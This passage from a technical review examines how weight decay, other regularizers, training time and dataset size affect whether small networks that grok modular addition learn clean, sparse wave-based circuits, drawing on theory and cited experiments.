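Varma and colleagues prove a related result for whole circuits that give identical outputs on the training data. If a circuit's output scales with its weights raised to a power of two or more, the solution with the lowest penalized loss puts all the strength in the most efficient circuit. If the power is below two, every circuit keeps some strength. Their simulation used a power of 1.2, so even in the best solution the memorizing table has an eighth of the strength of the generalizing one.

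A transformer passes signals through more than two matrices in a row, so this theorem suggests that training should remove the less efficient circuit completely. In semi-grokking, however, a mixture of circuits persists. This may be because real circuits share weights, so training cannot scale one down without affecting the other.

### From sparse products to low-rank matrices

Networks multiply matrices as well as single weights. A matrix stretches its input by different amounts along different directions. These amounts are its singular values, and its rank is the number of nonzero singular values. *Weight decay induces low-rank attention layers* (Kobayashi, Akram and von Oswald, 2024) studies the case where an effective matrix is the product of two trained matrices, A and B. The two-factor result then applies to each direction separately. Half the sum of all squared weights in A and B is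 at least the sum of the singular values of their product, with equality when A and B are balanced. The sum of the singular values is called the nuclear norm, and penalising it lowers rank in the same way that penalising |w| removes weights.

They work out a simple case, in which the product has to match a target matrix and the loss is half the squared error. Here λ multiplies a squared penalty in the loss. Each singular value s of the target becomes s − λ in the trained product, or zero if s is no larger than λ. If one matrix takes the place of the product, s becomes s/(1 + λ), which is never zero. With λ = 0.5, the formulas give:

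| Target | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product of two matrices | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| Single matrix | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.40 | 0.27 | 0.13 |

The product drops from rank five to rank three. The single matrix keeps all five directions and only weakens them.

Kobayashi and colleagues prove that the squared penalty on A and B leads to the same local minima as a nuclear norm penalty on their product, for any differentiable loss, apart from a limit on rank set by the shapes of A and B. Under plain gradient descent with very small steps, the loss gradient changes AᵀA and BᵀB by the same amount, so only the penalty affects their difference, which shrinks in proportion to e^(−2λt) over training time t. Once the difference is small, which happens well before training converges, the squared penalty is practically a penalty on the nuclear norm.

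The guarantee is weaker for AdamW, the optimizer in the standard recipe, because Kobayashi and colleagues show an equivalent penalty only under simplifying assumptions. They also tested AdamW on a small attention-only transformer that had to recall paired symbols. The matrices still became balanced, and a larger λ sped this up and lowered the rank. They measured lower ranks in language models too.

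The standard network fits this pattern because the map from its neurons to its scores is the product of two trained matrices and uses only about ten directions. But low rank doesn't explain why those directions are waves, since ten arbitrary directions would have the same rank.

### Why the directions are waves

*Feature emergence via margin maximization* (Morwani, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) derives the waves from the task itself by working out what a network with the largest possible normalized margin looks like. The margin on an example is the score of the right answer minus the highest score of any wrong answer, and a network's margin is its smallest margin on any training example. Dividing the network's margin by the right power of the weight norm gives the normalized margin, which is efficiency measured on the hardest example. As λ approaches zero, the solutions with the lowest penalized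 loss approach the largest possible normalized margin.

The network has one hidden layer. For inputs a and b, each neuron computes (uₐ + v_b)², multiplies the result by a weight w_c, and adds it to the score of each answer c. The square contains the product of uₐ and v_b, so the network can multiply. Each neuron thus has three lists of weights, one for each input and one for the output. Each list is a sum of waves.

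Terms that mix different frequencies cancel when averaged over all pairs of numbers. A neuron's contribution to the margin is then a sum over frequencies, in which each term is the product of one frequency's strengths in the three lists. If a neuron splits its squared weight equally between two frequencies, each strength falls by a factor of 1.41 and each product by a factor of 2.83. The two products together therefore give only 71% of what one frequency would give. Making up the loss takes 1.26 times the squared weight, the same factor as for splitting a three-factor product.

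Morwani and colleagues prove that in a network with the largest margin, every neuron uses a single frequency and the network as a whole uses every available frequency. Weights that are not sparse in frequencies can also fit all the pairs, but with a smaller margin. A similar theorem covers reorderings of up to five objects, with representations in place of frequencies.

The prediction that every frequency appears does not match the main network of Nanda and colleagues, which uses five frequencies, or the main S₅ network, which uses two representations. One likely reason is that the theorem measures weight size by cubing the norm of each neuron's weights and adding up the results. A squaring neuron's output also grows with the cube of its weights, so spreading an output over more neurons does not increase this total. Ordinary weight decay adds up squares instead, which would favour fewer neurons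 in the same network. Extra layers should also favour concentration, as in the calculation for three factors.

The theorem also assumes that the training set contains every possible pair, that the network has at least 448 neurons for a modulus of 113, and that λ is so small that the training loss goes to zero. Because the training set leaves no unseen pairs, the theorem doesn't cover whether or when a network generalizes. When Morwani and colleagues trained a network with the neurons and norm used in the theory, nearly all of the strength of each neuron's input weights was at one frequency. With ReLU neurons, the common kind that output zero for negative inputs, and an ordinary squared penalty, the strongest frequency held about 90% of that strength, slightly short of the predicted form.

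Single-frequency neurons may come from the training dynamics as well as from the final optimum. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, describe the measure in Morwani and colleagues' theorem as non-standard and instead analyse how frequencies grow during training. In their two-layer network, the input and output strengths of a frequency amplify each other's growth, so a small initial lead widens exponentially and one frequency comes to dominate each neuron. The gradient of the loss drives this competition. When the network was trained on every pair modulo 23, each of its 512 neurons settled on a single frequency, and together the neurons covered all 11 frequencies.

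If this account also holds for the standard network, weight decay may not be necessary for the basic wave structure. He and colleagues give it a narrower role in grokking. The network memorizes with noisy versions of the waves, and weight decay then prunes the noise, which would explain why the solution is clean more than why the network learns that algorithm.

### From fixed to learned features

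Other theories concern when the change happens. A network that starts with very large weights can fit its training data by moving each weight only slightly. Its hidden layers then compute almost the same features as they did at random initialization, and training only recombines them. Researchers call this the lazy or kernel regime, in contrast to the rich regime, where the features themselves change. Several theoretical papers, including work by Lyu and colleagues, describe grokking as a late move from the lazy regime to the rich one.

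According to *Flat Loss, Evolving Features* (Kumar and Sankaranarayanan, 2026), Lyu and colleagues found that when the initial weights have a large scale α and λ is small, the network switches from a solution with fixed features to one with maximum margin after a time of order (log α)/λ. The formula reflects exponential decay, since weights that shrink at rate λ take exactly (log α)/λ to go from scale α to scale 1. An initial scale of 10 would require a cumulative decay of about 2.3, which would take about 2,300 epochs at the standard recipe's decay rate and twice as long if λ were halved.

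In this account, unlike the efficiency account, weight decay helps by undoing an initial scale that was too large, so a network with small initial weights might not need it. Dmitry makes this point in his discussion with Kaarel, and reports that the modular-addition networks he trained with Nina Rimsky often generalized without explicit regularization. He and Rimsky also found that the choice of optimizer and a high learning rate mattered a lot, which neither account predicts.

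Tian's *Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking* (2025) divides the process more finely than earlier theories. According to He and colleagues, it distinguishes three stages: lazy learning, independent feature learning and interactive feature learning. Useful features first appear in the second stage and adjust to one another in the third, and only the third resembles cleanup.

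Much of the earlier theory applies to networks whose training loss is close to zero. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan show that this condition is not essential. They trained 20 networks with one hidden layer on addition modulo 31, using weight decay and an optimizer whose steps keep a fixed length even when gradients are small. Between updates 4,500 and 12,000, the training loss stayed positive and varied by less than 8%, and every training answer remained correct. Meanwhile, accuracy on unseen pairs rose from zero to above 90%. New output weights, fitted to the hidden features using only the training pairs, reached 90% accuracy on unseen pairs over 3,000 updates before the network did, so the features were useful well before the network's own output weights used them properly.

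Their proofs cover only networks with one hidden layer and specially constructed initial weights. In experiments that started from random weights, they saw similar behaviour in deeper networks and a one-block transformer.

### Compact is not the same as readable

The same experiment shows that a network can generalize without being clean. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan measured the share of variation in the hidden features that depends only on a + b, and found that it was only about 12% when the networks passed 90% accuracy on unseen pairs. Even in the ideal maximum-margin network of Morwani and colleagues, the share is just 40%, because squaring the sum of two waves also produces waves in a − b, 2a and 2b. These by-products remain in the most compact solution, so a researcher who counted them as leftovers would call that network mostly unclean.

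A solution can be compact without looking clean. Suppose somebody shuffles the names of the 113 numbers before training, consistently across inputs and answers. Training does not depend on the names, so it can produce the same weights with the rows in a different order, and therefore the same norm, rank and margin. But a Fourier transform over the new names would no longer show a few sharp frequencies, so the solution would look disordered to anyone who did not know the original order.

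Weight decay penalises large weights, regardless of how easily people can describe them. In modular addition, small weights and easy description go together because the task has a strong symmetry, the most efficient circuits reflect it, and mathematicians already had the right tools for describing it. Even there, compactness can make a network harder to read, as with the two attention heads that Nanda and colleagues think only enlarge the embeddings. A network that learned several tasks might also reduce the total size of its weights by using the same ones for every task, which would make its circuits harder to separate.

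The theory is also harder to apply beyond toy tasks. Efficiency is a comparison between circuits that each fit the whole training set, and modular addition has two distinct kinds, one slow and efficient, the other fast and inefficient. Varma and colleagues expect a language model to combine many circuits for spelling, grammar, arithmetic and so on, with a wide range of speeds and efficiencies. Since none of these circuits fits the data alone, the researchers consider efficiency less well defined there.

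## Experiments that change the regularizer or the training time

If weight decay removes memorized answers, a network trained without it should keep them and fail on unseen pairs. If the gradient of the loss produces the waves on its own, as He and colleagues argue, such a network could still generalize, but it would be noisier. Researchers have trained toy networks with different amounts of weight decay, with none, and with other regularizers instead. Most recorded when test accuracy rose, but far fewer checked whether the final weights were clean.

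### Stronger and weaker decay

Nanda and colleagues trained the standard network without weight decay (λ = 0) and changed nothing else. It fitted its training pairs but never generalized. Excluded loss did not rise either, so the circuit apparently did not form at all. They show a single run, which they describe as typical.

They also tried λ = 0.3 and λ = 3, but their account of these runs is inconsistent. They write, in both the text and the plot captions, that less decay makes generalization slower. But the average epoch counts they give increase with λ: about 3,000 at λ = 0.3, 5,000 to 10,000 at λ = 1, and 20,000 at λ = 3. The counts for 0.3 and 3 are probably swapped. If so, the networks generalized after a cumulative decay of about 6 at λ = 0.3, 5 to 10 at λ = 1, and 9 at λ = 3, which makes sense if the weights have to shrink by a certain amount first. The counts as printed give 0.9,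 5 to 10, and 60.

Newer sweeps show the same trend as the plots. In *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026) found that networks generalized sooner as weight decay (λ) rose from 1 to 8. In *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025) also found that stronger decay shortened the delay before generalization, until at a decay of 8 their network no longer generalized fully.

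Smaller problems seem to need stronger decay. With a modulus of 53, 30% of the pairs is about 840 examples. Nanda and colleagues found that networks trained on them never generalized at λ = 1 but did at λ = 5. They suggest that very small weights are enough to memorize so few pairs, so only aggressive decay favours learning the rule. Circuit efficiency implies that λ should affect only how quickly networks generalize, in which case the networks at λ = 1 would have needed more training.

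### Dropout and L1 penalties

Besides the three networks with 50% dropout described earlier, Nanda and colleagues trained three with 20% dropout, and all six generalized. The table compares them with one-layer networks trained with weight decay.

| Regularizer | Networks | Gini, embedding | Gini, neurons to scores | Variance in scores explained | Key frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight decay, λ = 1, modulus 113 | 6 | 0.62–0.80 | 0.77–0.91 | 64–99% | 2–5 |
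| Weight decay, λ = 5, modulus 53 | 5 | 0.56–0.67 | 0.68–0.80 | 89–98% | 3–4 |
| Dropout, 50% of neurons | 3 | 0.20–0.26 | 0.49–0.56 | 86–89% | 5–7 |
| Dropout, 20% of neurons | 3 | 0.19–0.20 | 0.45–0.46 | 71–74% | 8–9 |

Every network trained with weight decay is sparser than every dropout network, in both the embedding and the output stage. The comparison is not perfectly matched, because the six networks in the first row had more training data, and the networks with 20% dropout were slightly less accurate (about 99.6%) and had much higher test losses. But accuracy can't explain the whole gap, since two of the networks with 50% dropout had lower test losses than any network trained with weight decay. The table also gives no evidence that heavier decay always means more sparsity, although the two weight-decay rows differ in modulus as well as λ.

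An L1 penalty, which adds the absolute sizes of the weights to the loss, never produced generalization at any of the three strengths tested. Nanda and colleagues speculate that it concentrates the computation in few neurons, while the wave solution needs many. Prieto and colleagues point out instead that L1 pulls equally on weights of all sizes, and so may not restrain large weights enough.

This was a weak test of L1 because the penalty strengths, 1, 10 and 100, were so high. The network has more than 200,000 weights, so if the penalty is a plain sum of their absolute values, an average absolute weight of 0.01 would make it larger than 2,000 at strength 1, while the loss starts near 4.7. Nanda and colleagues also added the penalty to the gradient before the optimizer rescaled it. Once the penalty dominates the gradient, that rescaling cancels most of the difference between strengths, so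 the three settings may have been nearly the same experiment. Truong and colleagues cite Notsawo and colleagues (2025), who found that penalties favouring sparsity or low rank did lead to grokking.

### Why training stalls without decay

The failure at λ = 0 may come from rounding errors. Prieto and colleagues trained feed-forward networks and one-layer transformers on addition modulo 113 without any regularizer. These networks turn scores into probabilities with softmax, which raises e to the power of each score and divides by the sum. In the usual 32-bit arithmetic, adding a number much smaller than 10⁻⁷ to 1 gives exactly 1. Once the right answer's score is about 17 higher than every other score, the other terms are too small to change the sum. The computed probability is then exactly 1, the loss is exactly 0, and training on that example no longer raises the right answer's score. Prieto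 and colleagues call this Softmax Collapse.

With larger training sets, Prieto and colleagues' feed-forward networks began to generalize without weight decay, then stopped improving when the collapse began. Computing the softmax in 64-bit arithmetic delayed the collapse and let test accuracy rise further, while 16-bit arithmetic made it happen earlier. When the networks trained on only 40% of the pairs, the collapse came before test accuracy had improved at all. As a check, the researchers took a network that was generalizing normally and set the gradients for the right answers to zero from epoch 6,000, and it stopped learning in much the same way.

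The scores get this large because scaling them up keeps lowering the loss. Prieto and colleagues found that once a network had fitted its training pairs, the updates to the output layer lined up with the existing weights, with a cosine similarity of up to 0.9, so they mainly made the weights larger. Weight decay pulls in exactly the opposite direction, and the researchers argue that it leads to generalization mainly by stopping this growth and the rounding errors that follow.

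They tested the argument with StableMax, a replacement for softmax that uses x + 1 in place of eˣ for positive scores and 1/(1 − x) for negative ones. If the right answer scores 20 and the 112 wrong answers score 0, softmax in 32-bit arithmetic gives the right answer a probability of exactly 1. StableMax gives it 21/133, or about 16%, so the network can still learn a lot from the example. With StableMax and no regularizer, feed-forward networks that had been stuck at chance on 40% of the pairs generalized after a delay. Their weight norm grew substantially during this process, so late generalization requires neither weight decay nor shrinking weights.

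Prieto and colleagues also changed the optimizer. Their method, ⊥Grad, removes from the gradient g the part that points along the weights w:

g − ((w · g)/(w · w)) · w

The remaining update can change the weight vector's direction but barely increases its length. Networks trained this way generalized almost as soon as they fitted their training pairs, sooner than networks trained with the best weight decay value in the sweep. A transformer trained on subtraction answered all the unseen pairs correctly within 400 steps.

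There is much less evidence that these networks are clean. Prieto and colleagues plot the output-layer frequencies of a feed-forward network trained with StableMax and no weight decay, and find sparsity similar to what Nanda and colleagues found. They call these "very superficial results", report no Gini coefficient or variance explained, and don't include a similar plot for ⊥Grad. The plot is still evidence against the view that sparse waves need weight decay, and it fits the account of He and colleagues, but it doesn't show how much else is left in the network.

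Earlier work had also produced grokking without weight decay. Thilak and colleagues (2022) found that optimizers like Adam can cause sudden spikes in the training loss, which they called slingshots, and that generalization can follow. Prieto and colleagues suspect that a spike moves the network out of Softmax Collapse. Nanda and colleagues could induce spikes in a one-layer network by lowering the precision of the loss calculation, but many of their regularized networks generalized without spikes.

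Gromov (2023) and Kumar and colleagues (2024) trained shallow networks with a squared-error loss and no regularization. This loss increases when scores overshoot their targets, so the scores cannot grow indefinitely. Prieto and colleagues found that networks with more than one hidden layer did not generalize in the same settings.

On whether the solutions are clean, *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) cites Gromov's paper and that of Nanda and colleagues as showing that the input and output weights of many neurons concentrate at matching frequencies. Prieto and colleagues discuss the experiments of Thilak and of Kumar only in terms of whether and when the networks generalized, so those results, as described there, are not evidence for or against clean solutions without weight decay.

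### Holding the weight norm fixed

Truong and colleagues tested whether the size of the weights controls the delay. They first trained feed-forward networks on 40% of the pairs modulo 59, with λ = 1 and no constraint on the weight norm. These networks passed 90% test accuracy when their norm had fallen to about 55, a value that varied by only 1–2% when they changed the amount of training data. They then repeated the training, but once a network had memorized its training pairs, they rescaled all its weights after every step to clamp the norm at a chosen multiple of that value. They later did the same with a one-layer transformer without LayerNorm.

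| Held norm, relative to free training | Steps to 90% test accuracy, feed-forward | Steps to 90% test accuracy, transformer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 1,492 | 718 |
| 1.00 | 4,077 | 6,608 |
| 1.15 | 13,426 | 73,966 |
| 1.20 | not in this series | 99,920 |
| 1.30 | 27,925 | not tested |

The networks generalized at every norm the clamp imposed, so they don't have to reach one particular norm. Over most of the range, each extra 10% of norm multiplied the waiting time by about 2.1 in the feed-forward network and 4.7 in the transformer. At the highest norm, no feed-forward network generalized within 20,000 steps, so a researcher who stopped training by then would have concluded that large weights prevent generalization.

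The clamp also cancels weight decay almost exactly, because it undoes the shrinking after every step. The clamped networks therefore learned from gradients alone at a fixed norm, which closely resembles training with ⊥Grad. This supports the idea that weight decay speeds up generalization by limiting the network's overall scale, which other methods can also do.

Weight decay below λ = 1 evidently does reach part of the norm range of the slow, high-norm runs, although Truong and colleagues claim that no amount of decay can reproduce those runs. They base the claim on free runs with λ of 1 or more, but they also report that freely trained networks at λ = 0.3 generalized at a norm of about 63, the same as in the clamped runs at 1.15.

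The clamp had much less effect on a transformer with LayerNorm, where holding the norm of one group of weights too high delayed generalization by at most a factor of two. The size of the weights before a LayerNorm hardly affects the model's answers.

In the free runs, the embedding became concentrated on fewer frequencies while the norm was falling. But Truong and colleagues do not report sparsity for each clamp level, so their experiment does not show whether a network held at a low norm ends up cleaner than one held at a high norm.

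### Decay as a filter

Wang and colleagues provide the most direct evidence that weight decay removes memorized answers from a network that already generalizes. They trained a network with 2,000 hidden neurons on 80% of the pairs modulo 113, but gave a tenth of those pairs random answers. No rule predicts the random answers, so accuracy on these roughly 1,000 pairs shows how much the network has memorized. The results depended strongly on λ:

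| λ | Correctly labelled training pairs | Randomly labelled training pairs | Unseen pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | learned | memorized | 0% |
| 0.0001 | learned | memorized | almost 100% |
| 0.0005 | learned | forgotten | high accuracy |
| 0.001 | training does not converge | training does not converge | training does not converge |

The networks at λ = 0.0001 and λ = 0.0005 both generalize, but only the network at λ = 0.0001 still holds about 1,000 memorized exceptions. This difference would not have shown up in accuracy on unseen pairs. The random answers make the test artificial, because they make the memorized part of the network useful. In an ordinary dataset, the rule already gives the correct answer for every training pair, so even weak decay might eventually remove the memorized answers.

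These values of λ look tiny compared with those in the standard recipe because Wang and colleagues used Adam and added the penalty to the loss. They needed roughly 1,000 times as much weight decay to reproduce most of their results with AdamW.

Their theory explains how decay could also select which waves appear in the first place. In each neuron, a frequency has three strengths, one for each input and one for the output. The gradient makes each strength grow in proportion to the product of the other two, while decay shrinks it in proportion to itself. If all three equal x, then

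dx/dt = Cx² − λx

where C is a constant set by the task. The right-hand side is positive only if x is larger than λ/C. A wave that starts above this threshold grows faster and faster, and one that starts below it dies out. Doubling λ doubles the threshold.

In their trained networks, the norms of most neurons shrank towards zero, and the few neurons that grew were each dominated by one frequency. The derivation holds only while the weights are small, so it describes how the waves start but not the later cleanup. It also suggests that weight decay does not cause the neurons to become periodic, since the growth term produces waves even when λ is zero.

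### Architecture, activation function and optimizer

The effect of weight decay depends on the rest of the set-up. Manir and Rupa (2026), in *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*, trained networks on 20% of the pairs modulo 97 and concluded that weight decay is the dominant control and that grokking occurs only in a narrow range of strengths. Architecture mattered less once they had tuned each type of network. On average, transformers generalized 50,800 steps after fitting their training pairs, and feed-forward networks 45,600 steps after. But the transformers used AdamW and the feed-forward networks used plain gradient descent with a different weight decay strength, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of architecture.

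Manir and Rupa's results for activation functions, which determine how a neuron responds to its input, are harder to interpret. They tried three functions in four-layer networks under two configurations, with five runs each:

| Activation function | λ = 0.002, learning rate 0.01, 256 neurons per layer | λ = 0.0005, learning rate 0.03, 512 neurons per layer |
|---|---|---|
| GELU (a smooth relative of ReLU) | 0 of 5 generalized | 5 of 5 |
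| ReLU | 2 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Tanh | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

They attribute GELU's failure to weight decay too strong for the network to memorize its training pairs. This may be right, but the learning rate and the width changed along with λ, and the shrinkage per step (learning rate times λ) differed by only a third. The same problem affects their finding that four-layer networks without extra stabilization fail to generalize, since GELU networks with four wider layers succeeded every time. These comparisons measure when test accuracy reached 99%, not sparsity.

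In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) examined the finished networks to measure how many neurons contribute to the output, which is different from how many frequencies the network uses. Their reference network had 256 neurons in its first hidden layer and learned addition modulo 31 with Adam and a penalty in the gradient. The effective number of neurons in that layer, based on the size of their outgoing weights, was only 154, and about 84 neurons were nearly unused.

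Sager and colleagues attribute the unused neurons to the balance between each neuron's gradient and the penalty on its weights. Adam rescales the sum of the two, so in a neuron with a weak gradient the penalty dominates and the weights shrink toward zero. When they equalized the length of every neuron's gradient in the layer, without changing its direction, participation rose to 254 neurons. Scaling each neuron's weight decay to its gradient had much the same effect. In a layer of 2,048 neurons, the reference network used the equivalent of 332 and the equalized network 2,046.

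Both kinds of network used the same wave algorithm. In each, a fitted trigonometric formula alone got every unseen pair right. The networks were slightly less accurate (99.8% for the reference and 97.6% for the equalized version), so their errors must come from whatever the formula leaves out. Decay can therefore empty neurons without changing the algorithm, and how many it empties depends on the optimizer. Sager and colleagues tried eight optimizers in place of Adam, and only Nero, which rescales each neuron separately, spread the computation over nearly the whole layer.

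This effect probably matters less in the standard recipe, because AdamW applies weight decay separately from the gradient. Also, the main network of Nanda and colleagues uses only a few frequencies, but most of its neurons show a clear wave.

### Training after accuracy is perfect

In Nanda and colleagues' main network, the Gini coefficients were still rising steeply when test accuracy approached 100%, so stopping then would have left the network less sparse. The 26,000 epochs after cleanup matter much less, since the researchers describe them as a stable phase.

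The effect of stopping training early depends on the measure. In the reference networks of Sager and colleagues, the share of participating neurons was 0.997 when the network had just fitted its training pairs. It had fallen to between 0.59 and 0.67 by the time test accuracy reached 95%, and it later changed by at most 0.05. So the computation became concentrated in fewer neurons mostly during the delay before generalization. But in *At-Grok Is Not Converged*, Truong measured effective rank and found that in some networks most of the compression came after generalization. Apparently, the neurons and frequencies a network uses can stabilize well before its surplus directions disappear.

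Later training can still reorganize a network if the training rule changes. Sager and colleagues took a network that had generalized under the reference rule and switched it to equalized gradients at epoch 20,000. Its computation spread over more neurons while test accuracy stayed above 95%. The small circuit had lasted until then because the reference rule kept maintaining it.

None of these measurements separates the effect of training time from the effect of weight decay. If a network kept getting sparser after an experimenter switched off weight decay, the gradient alone would be responsible.

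### Effects of decay, of regularization and of time

Dropout, holding the weight norm fixed, and changing the softmax can all produce late generalization without weight decay, even though the softmax change does not restrain the weights. Weight decay is the most familiar way to keep training from stalling, and its strength strongly affects the delay before generalization. The wave algorithm isn't specific to weight decay either, since the cosine formula fits the dropout networks fairly well and waves also appear in the StableMax network.

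The evidence for a specific effect of weight decay is strongest for the removal of leftovers. Wang and colleagues changed only λ and got two networks that generalized, one with memorized exceptions and one without. The large gap in Gini coefficients between weight decay and dropout also suggests a specific effect, but it is based on only six dropout networks, which may have needed more training. The sparse StableMax network is evidence against such an effect, because it was trained without weight decay. Comparing its Gini coefficient with that of the same architecture trained with weight decay would show how much sparsity the decay adds.

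Training time has a more limited role. Cleanup takes several thousand epochs in the standard recipe, and it is incomplete if training stops as soon as the network reaches perfect accuracy. Beyond that point, longer training mostly lowers rank, at least in the networks where Truong measured it. No experiment has yet shown that longer training without weight decay makes a network cleaner.

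## Experiments that change the amount of data

The dataset is the easiest part of the training setup to change on its own, because an experimenter can add training pairs without changing the optimizer, λ or the number of epochs. If small datasets make networks clean, a network trained on most of the pairs should be messier than the standard one. The circuit efficiency theory predicts that it should be cleaner, because memorizing takes larger weights as the number of examples grows.

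### How much data a network needs

Nanda and colleagues trained copies of the standard network on different shares of the 12,769 pairs modulo 113, with weight decay λ = 1. Networks trained on 10% or 20% of the pairs memorized their training sets and had not generalized after 40,000 epochs. Those trained on 30% to 50% grokked, and did so sooner with more data. On 60% or more, test loss fell together with training loss. The networks memorized at about the same speed in every case, so more data only made them generalize sooner.

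The networks trained on 20% of the pairs may have needed longer training. That share is about 2,550 pairs, which is above the 1,500 to 2,050 at which Varma and colleagues found networks stuck between the two solutions. Zhu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Critical Data Size of Language Models from a Grokking Perspective*, also trained one-layer transformers on addition modulo 113. With 1,000 or 1,500 pairs, their networks stayed below 50% test accuracy. With 2,000, a network fitted its training pairs within 500 steps but took about 3,500 to reach 100% test accuracy. With much more data, the delay disappeared. As in the experiments of Nanda and colleagues, adding data led first to late generalization and then to immediate generalization, though the changes occurred at different amounts of data.

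The number of examples does not settle the outcome by itself. Nanda and colleagues also changed the modulus, which changes how many pairs exist:

| Modulus | Share of pairs | Training pairs | Training pairs that contain a given number | Generalization at λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 53 | 30% | 840 | 32 | never (late at λ = 5) |
| 113 | 20% | 2,550 | 45 | not within 40,000 epochs |
| 113 | 30% | 3,830 | 68 | late |
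| 113 | 60% | 7,660 | 136 | at once |
| 401 | 5% | 8,040 | 40 | never |
| 401 | 10% | 16,080 | 80 | never |
| 401 | 20% | 32,160 | 160 | at once |
| 401 | 30% | 48,240 | 241 | at once |

With a modulus of 401 and 30% of the pairs, the networks generalized at once at every λ from 0.3 to 8. Nanda and colleagues attribute this to the larger dataset, which favours the rule from the start. But networks trained on 10% of the pairs failed to generalize, even though they had more training examples than there are pairs modulo 113. The rule probably requires larger weights at this modulus, because the network has to separate more answers that lie closer together on each circle.

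The researchers could not produce grokking at 401, but they may have skipped the amounts of data where it occurs, which could be a narrow range between 10% and 20%.

The boundary is less sharp on ordinary text. Zhu and colleagues trained one-layer transformers to classify film reviews from IMDB and customer reviews from Yelp. To induce grokking, they made the initial weights ten times larger and used weak decay (0.01). On IMDB, test accuracy stayed at chance for about 350,000 steps and then jumped to around 87%. But accuracy changed gradually with the amount of data, and cutting the Yelp data to a tenth lowered it by only about 5%. Unlike modular addition, which has one exact rule, review classification allows many partly correct solutions. These experiments measured accuracy, so they don't show whether any of the networks learned a clean solution.

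### Clean without a delay

The most important comparison for the popular explanation is between networks that generalized late and networks that generalized at once. Nanda and colleagues measured cleanness in one network for each share of the data from 40% to 90%. They also measured five networks with a modulus of 109. These behaved just like the standard network, so they give a better idea of how much late generalizers vary. The last column of the table gives the average fit between pure waves in a + b and the signals that the output stage reads from the neurons.

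| Network | Generalization | Gini, embedding | Gini, neurons to scores | Variance in scores explained | Fit of neuron signals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modulus 109, five runs | late | 0.68–0.78 | 0.82–0.86 | 95.2–98.5% | 94.7–98.1% |
| Modulus 113, 40% of pairs | late | 0.76 | 0.79 | 94.9% | 83.3% |
| Modulus 113, 50% | late | 0.75 | 0.77 | 91.2% | 85.2% |
| Modulus 113, 60% | at once | 0.79 | 0.84 | 96.4% | 95.7% |
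| Modulus 113, 70% | at once | 0.80 | 0.91 | 99.0% | 98.9% |
| Modulus 113, 80% | at once | 0.62 | 0.80 | 63.9% | 94.1% |
| Modulus 113, 90% | at once | 0.79 | 0.88 | 98.6% | 98.7% |

The networks trained on 70% and 90% of the pairs are cleaner than all seven late generalizers on every measure. A network therefore does not need a long period of memorization to end up clean, and a larger training set does not make it messier. But every network in the table was trained with weight decay λ = 1, and the early generalizers kept training with it long after they generalized, so the comparison does not show whether a network with this much data would be clean without weight decay.

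These results do not establish that more data steadily makes networks cleaner. The low signal fits at 40% and 50% are averages over signals that vary widely, so one poorly fitting frequency could account for most of the gap. In the five networks trained on 30% of the pairs, every signal had a fit above 92%.

The network trained on 80% of the pairs is still an exception, but the Pizza algorithm is unlikely to be the cause. If the network used that algorithm, its signals would contain the factor |cos(πk(a − b)/113)|, and a pure wave in a + b could explain only about 81% of their variance. The measured fit was 94.1%. More probably, the network's scores contain output outside the two frequencies that Nanda and colleagues counted as key. An output stage with only two equally strong frequencies would have a Gini coefficient of 0.96, well above this network's 0.80.

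### Training on every pair

He et al. trained their network on all 529 pairs modulo 23, so there were no held-out pairs to test it on. Their equations describe how frequencies compete within each neuron until only one remains, and which one that is.

Every wave has a strength and a phase, which is the position of its peaks. For one frequency in one neuron, let α be its strength in the input weights and β its strength in the output weights. The mismatch D is twice the input phase minus the output phase. While the weights are small and the neurons square their inputs, training on all pairs with modulus p gives approximately

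dα/dt = 2pαβ · cos D

dβ/dt = pα² · cos D

dD/dt = −p(4β − α²/β) · sin D

A frequency grows fastest when its mismatch, D, is zero, and D moves towards zero under the starting conditions that He and colleagues analyse. Each frequency follows its own three equations without affecting the others. If all frequencies start equally strong, the one with the smallest initial mismatch becomes dominant because its growth speeds up first.

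Weight decay does not appear in these equations. The experiments are less clear, because He and colleagues used AdamW with a learning rate of 0.0001 but report no weight decay coefficient for the runs on all pairs. They introduce weight decay only when they turn to grokking. If they left the coefficient at PyTorch's default of 0.01, even 100,000 steps would shrink an unused weight by only about a tenth. Unless they used a much larger value without reporting it, weight decay did little to produce these single-frequency neurons.

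For the grokking experiment, He and colleagues trained the network on a random 75% of the pairs with λ = 2. By about step 2,200 it had memorized its training set, and its neurons already tended towards single frequencies, with noise at the others. They call this a perturbed version of the wave solution. So memorizing and learning the waves were not fully separate processes here, unlike in the efficiency theory, where two distinct circuits compete.

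Test accuracy at that point was around 70% because of the network's design, though it could be mistaken for partial generalization. The network adds the inputs' embeddings together, so it gives the same answer for 3 + 5 and 5 + 3. With 75% of the pairs in training, about 72% of the test pairs appear in the training set in reverse order. The network got those right and failed completely on pairs it had seen in neither order.

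Up to about step 10,000, the leading frequencies kept growing while weight decay pruned the others, and test loss fell sharply. The overall weight norm was still growing, so this part of the cleanup did not require it to shrink. After that, the loss gradient was weak, decay dominated, and test accuracy rose slowly towards 100%.

The two experiments differ in both data and decay, so comparing them suggests, but cannot alone establish, that missing data creates the noise and decay removes it. A run on 75% of the pairs without decay would show whether the noise stays, and a run on all pairs with λ = 2 would show whether decay still removes any noise.

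Some impurities that don't come from memorization remain even with complete data. He et al. prove that when squaring neurons cover all frequencies evenly, the scores for inputs a and b peak at the right answer, with peaks half as high at 2a and 2b. For 3 + 5 modulo 23, the network gives its highest score to 8 but also gives raised scores to 6 and 10. With ReLU neurons, even a neuron that starts with a single frequency gains some strength at multiples of that frequency during training, by an amount that falls with the square of the multiple.

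### Fresh examples at every step

A network that never sees the same example twice gains nothing from memorizing individual answers. Nanda and colleagues tested this condition on three other tasks, with the standard learning rate and λ:

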